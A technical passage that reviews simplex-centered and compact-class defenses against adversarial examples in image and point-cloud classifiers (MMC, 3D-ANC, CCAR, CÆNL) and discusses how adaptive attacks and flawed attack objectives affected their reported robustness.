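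Earlier work had found that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an accurate one. Pang and colleagues hoped to make better use of the existing examples by packing the features of each class densely together. They showed that under MMC the density of features around a center rises steeply as the loss falls. They argued that under cross-entropy, training can always lower the loss by moving features further outward, so the features spread out. Papyan and colleagues later found that features also gather under cross-entropy when their scatter is measured relative to the distance between classes.

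The main experiments used a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with centers of length 10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and under 50-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. The targeted attack aims at a single wrong class for each image.

| Loss and centers | Clean | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, learned classifier | 92.9% | 3.6% | under 1% |
| Cross-entropy plus a pull toward learned centers | 92.8% | 4.3% | under 1% |
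| Cross-entropy, fixed simplex centers | 92.4% | 9.7% | under 1% |
| Squared distance, random centers | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Squared distance, simplex centers (MMC) | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |

### Compact classes or simplex angles

The row with random centers controls for the angles between centers. Pang and colleagues drew the centers at random from a sphere of the same radius and kept the loss unchanged. Under the untargeted attack, this network gained 14.8 percentage points over cross-entropy and the simplex added another 6.4, so about 70% of the simplex network's gain did not depend on the simplex.

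However, the control changes the angles only modestly, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In 64 dimensions, for example, their cosines average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.125, while every pair of centers in the ten-class simplex has a cosine of $-0.11$. Some random pairs will be noticeably closer together than the simplex pairs, but the typical distance between two centers differs by only 5% between the two arrangements.

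The third row uses an earlier method from members of the same team, which combines the simplex centers with cross-entropy. The simplex seems to add six points of accuracy under the untargeted attack, but the targeted attack brings accuracy below 1%, as it does for an ordinary network. So even in the original evaluation, the simplex gave no protection by itself, and any resistance to the attacks came with the squared-distance loss.

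That loss makes the classes compact, but it also changes what an attack has to optimize, which seems to affect the results in the table. An untargeted attack has an easier task than one that must reach a particular class, so it should leave fewer images correctly classified. In the first three rows, it leaves more. The MMC network shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, with 21.9% correct under the untargeted attack and 15.1% under the targeted one. The untargeted attacks were clearly missing errors that the targeted attacks found.

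### An attack on every center

Tramèr and colleagues included MMC among the thirteen defenses they re-evaluated. They first observed that when the negative squared distances are used as logits for cross-entropy, the largest logit is usually near 0 and the others near $-200$. This is because two simplex centers of length 10 lie 14.9 apart, which gives a squared distance of 222. A feature on its own center therefore gives every other class a probability of about $e^{-222}$, or $10^{-96}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so the gradient rounds to zero, which is a form of gradient masking.

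Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a warning, because rescaling should not help an attack. They then dropped cross-entropy and attacked the quantity that the network uses to decide. For each wrong class $i$ in turn, they searched for a perturbation that minimizes

$$\|h(x+\delta)-\mu_i^\star\|_2^2.$$

The attack succeeds if any of the nine attempts changes the label. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a radius of 0.031, which is just under 8/255.

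Before publishing, the team contacted the creators of all thirteen defenses. The creators of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the creators of the other did not reply.

### Two accounts of the original evaluation

Pang and colleagues devote a section and an appendix of the published MMC paper to adaptive attacks, and describe all their PGD results for MMC as adaptive. This contradicts Tramèr and colleagues, who write that MMC had no adaptive evaluation and that the original attacks maximized cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues' targeted attack minimizes $\tfrac12\|h-\mu_t^\star\|_2^2$ for a target class $t$. The attack that later broke the defense used the same objective, apart from the factor of one half.

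Neither paper explains the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues may have worked from an earlier draft, or from code that still used cross-entropy, but this is a guess. Their starting accuracy of 24% is close to the 24.8% in the published table, although the two papers attribute these figures to different losses.

The number of targets could account for much of the gap in results. Pang and colleagues aimed at one wrong class per image, and the network still classified 26.6% of images correctly. If attempts at different classes failed independently, four of them would leave $0.266^4$, or 0.5%, correct. Real attempts are not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but nine attempts would only have to match about four independent ones to lower accuracy that far. More steps in the targeted attack also lowered accuracy at first, from 48.7% with 10 steps to 26.6% with 50, but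 Pang and colleagues found little further change with 100 or 200.

Their untargeted attack had a more basic problem. It maximizes the feature's distance from its own center, which can grow without the feature approaching any other class. Suppose a feature starts on its center $\mu_y^\star$, which has length 10. Moving it halfway to another center brings it to the decision boundary and raises the loss from 0 to 27.8. Moving it straight outward to $2\mu_y^\star$ raises the loss to 50 but makes the network more confident in the correct class. The gradient is also small near the center, because the squared distance is flat at its minimum, and the attack starts by pushing the feature in whatever direction it already deviates. The targeted loss has a large gradient there, which pushes the feature straight toward the target.

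Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that several defenses had used inconsistent losses. An attack can find the exact maximum of an inconsistent loss and still fail. The distance from a feature's own center is adapted to the defense, but it is not a consistent loss in this sense.

### Checks that did not reveal the problem

Pang and colleagues looked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. Under the untargeted version with 128 points per estimate, the network still classified 57% of images correctly. Accuracy fell to 41% with 4,096 points and 37% with 8,192. The last figure was close to the 36% under PGD with the same number of steps, and they concluded that the robustness was real.

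But SPSA, which does not use the network's gradients, maximized the same loss as PGD. Their agreement suggests that the gradients of this loss were accurate, which rules out one kind of masking. Both attacks could still have failed because maximizing this loss did not lead to misclassification.

A more informative result in the same paper came from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which has no fixed radius and searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the label. Pang and colleagues gave it a better objective, the difference between the squared distances to the nearest wrong center and to the right one. This difference changes sign exactly at the decision boundary. The average perturbation the attack found was 0.17 for MMC, compared with 0.07 for cross-entropy and 0.63 for an adversarially trained network.

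If the average distance is 0.17, at most a third of the images can withstand the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.17, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each value by less than 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. These figures were an early sign of the later break. They also suggest that MMC may have had a small real effect, since fooling the network took perturbations more than twice as large as for cross-entropy. However, like DeepFool, this attack only gives an upper limit on the true distance, and the comparison doesn't include random centers.

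The gain against random noise is better supported because it does not depend on the quality of an attack. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to every pixel value, accuracy was 52.0% with cross-entropy alone, 57.9% with cross-entropy and the simplex centers, and 69.3% with MMC. This agrees with the part of the 2020 claim about random noise, although most of the improvement again came with the squared-distance loss.

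### Adding adversarial training

MMC can also serve as the loss in adversarial training. Pang and colleagues trained networks on images perturbed by 10 steps of PGD at 8/255, using targeted attacks in one case and untargeted attacks in the other. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD.

| Training attack and loss | Clean | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
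| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 31.2% | 16.0% |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0% | 67.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% | 38.5% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% | 39.9% | 27.7% |

With targeted training attacks, MMC gains 5.7 points under the untargeted attack at 8/255 but loses 2.8 points under the targeted attack, which uses the better objective. The results at 16/255 are also suspicious. When the radius doubles, accuracy under the untargeted attack falls by 31.8 points for the cross-entropy network but only 8.4 for the MMC network, and the untargeted attack again leaves slightly more images correct than the targeted one. The apparent gain probably comes from the untargeted attack's weak objective, as before.

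With untargeted training attacks, MMC leads by 1.1 points under the untargeted attack at 8/255 and by 0.7 points under the targeted one. It also leads by 0.9 points on clean images, which leaves almost no gain in robustness to attribute to the simplex.

Pang and colleagues ran these experiments before AutoAttack existed, and Tramèr and colleagues report no attack on MMC combined with adversarial training. They did find that many defenses combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist the ones it misses. MMC could have this problem because its untargeted training attack may move features away from their centers without moving them toward another class.

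A more recent method tries to separate the classes during adversarial training without prescribing a simplex. Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, start from the observation that features of different classes often overlap even in adversarially trained networks. For each attacked image, the method finds the nearest features from other classes and removes the part of the image's feature that points along them. With a single neighbor $n$, such a projection replaces $h$ by

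$$h-\frac{\langle h,n\rangle}{\|n\|_2^2}\,n,$$

which is at a right angle to $n$. In a simplex, different classes are already slightly more than a right angle apart, so the method mainly affects classes that are closer together than that.

Singh and colleagues also argue that their correction of the logits reduces the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. A simplex geometry alone does not constrain $L$. In their abstract, they describe the results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as competitive with leading adversarial training methods, but they do not mention an adaptive attack there.

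### A simplex for point clouds

The largest reported gains from a built-in simplex are on three-dimensional data. A point cloud represents an object, such as a chair, by the coordinates of points on its surface. An attacker can shift, add or delete points. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, observed that features of different classes overlap heavily in existing point-cloud networks, even for clean objects or when the networks have defenses. They proposed separating the classes with a classifier whose weight vectors form a simplex.

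The training loss pulls each feature $h$ toward the weight vector $w_y$ of its class:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{E_WE_H}}\left(\langle w_y,h\rangle-\sqrt{E_WE_H}\right)^2,$$

where $E_W$ and $E_H$ cap the squared lengths of the weights and features. Two additions deal with peculiarities of the data. Some classes have more than ten times as many examples as others, so the simplex may rotate as a whole during training to fit them better. Other classes, such as desks and tables, have very similar shapes. A further term therefore pushes each feature away from the mean of the nearest wrong class and toward the mean of its own.

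Huang and colleagues tested three networks on ModelNet40, a dataset with 40 classes of objects. They first used five standard attacks, then four designed to preserve the object's shape. In the table, the first three columns of results are averages over the standard attacks, and the last is the full method's lowest accuracy under any of the nine attacks.

| Network | No defense | Simplex classifier only | Full method | Full method, strongest attack |
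| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 39.5% | 77.6% | 78.8% | 53.0% |
| DGCNN | 27.2% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 28.4% |
| PCT | 47.5% | 75.8% | 77.3% | 24.6% |

For DGCNN, the best competing defense averaged 46.9% under the standard attacks. Most of the gain in all three networks appears in the simplex classifier column, but that column also includes the new loss, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the geometry from that of the loss. With 40 classes, the angles in a simplex are 91.5 degrees, only slightly wider than the 90 degrees that random weight vectors would average. A control with random vectors, like the one for MMC, would show whether the exact angles matter.

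The averages also overstate the robustness, because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. For all three networks this was ShapeInvariant, which restricts the directions points can move. Under this attack, the defended networks were still far more accurate than the undefended ones, which scored between 2.5% and 18.7%. But on DGCNN and PCT, a defense that mixes points from different training objects did better, at 41.9% and 35.7% respectively.

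None of the nine attacks was adapted to 3D-ANC. An adaptive attack could follow the attack on MMC and push the feature toward each of the 39 other weight vectors in turn. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defense, including any preprocessing, so the attack would also have to account for the filter that removes outlying points before classification. They also recommend studying the attack's loss whenever a defense changes the training loss, as 3D-ANC does. Until someone runs such an attack, the 80.9% accuracy is as provisional as MMC's original 24.8% and may fall a long way under a better attack.

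### Separate blocks in place of a simplex

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, set out to replace the simplex with a different geometry. They object that in a simplex every dimension of the feature space carries information about every class. CCAR instead reserves a separate block of dimensions for each class. A ResNet-18 with 512 features and 100 classes has five per class, with twelve left over. During training, a penalty discourages activity outside the block $I_y$ of an image's own class:

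$$\frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j\in O_y}h_j^2,$$

where $O_y$ contains all dimensions outside $I_y$. The network adds this to cross-entropy with a weight of 3. Features may still vary within their own block.

This geometry can become a simplex once the class means are centered. If the penalty reaches zero, the class means lie in separate blocks and are at right angles to each other. If they also have the same length $r$, subtracting the average over all classes gives each pair an inner product of $-r^2/C$ and each vector a squared length of $r^2(C-1)/C$. The cosine is then $-1/(C-1)$, so the centered means form an exact simplex. By the usual metrics, such a network would satisfy NC2 but not necessarily NC1. CCAR departs from neural collapse mainly by avoiding the complete collapse of each class to a point and by restricting how the features can be rotated.

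Samanta and colleagues offer a proof of robustness, but like the 2020 argument it concerns the last layer. Their theorem states that the decision stays the same if a disturbance $\delta$ of the feature is shorter than

$$\min_{k\ne y}\frac{\langle w_y,h\rangle}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}.$$

If the feature and the weight vectors have length 1 and the feature points along $w_y$, this distance is 0.707. For a simplex with 100 classes and means of length 1, it would be 0.711.

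Samanta and colleagues compared CCAR with plain cross-entropy on ImageNet-100, in networks trained with 40% of the labels corrupted. CCAR was more accurate under Gaussian noise and single-step gradient attacks, but about as accurate as cross-entropy under 20 steps of PGD. They conclude that their geometry does not resist iterative attacks.

The CCAR experiments included neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack. This matters less than for 3D-ANC, because ordinary PGD had already removed CCAR's advantage and a stronger attack can only lower the measured robustness. CCAR still made the features more compact. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was 2.44 with CCAR and 0.77 without it.

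### Compact classes without a claim of robustness

Alqithami used a penalty that encourages compact classes in CÆNL to improve accuracy with few labels. Citing Su and colleagues, Alqithami treated robustness as a separate question from the start. One of Alqithami's theorems links compactness to accuracy on clean images. If $W$ is the average squared distance of a feature from its class mean, and $D$ is the smallest distance between two class means, then assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean misclassifies at most a fraction $4W/D^2$ of images when all classes are equally common. Halving $W$ halves this bound if $D$ stays the same.

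No such bound follows for attacked images. Alqithami used the standard version of AutoAttack and did not design an adaptive attack for the method, but accuracy was already so close to zero that one could hardly have lowered it further.

Alqithami also states what a guarantee would require. Let $m_j(x)$ be the lead of the correct logit over the logit of class $j$, and let $L_j$ limit how fast this lead can change, per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance, anywhere within the radius $\varepsilon$. The decision is safe if

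$$m_j(x)>\varepsilon L_j$$

for every wrong class $j$. With a lead of 10 and a radius of 8/255, $L_j$ has to be below 319. An input image in these experiments has 224 by 224 pixels and 150,528 values, and the attacker can change all of them at once. The lead may therefore change by only about 0.002, on average, per unit of change in each value. The penalty in CÆNL has no term that keeps these slopes small, and neither do the losses of MMC, 3D-ANC and CCAR.
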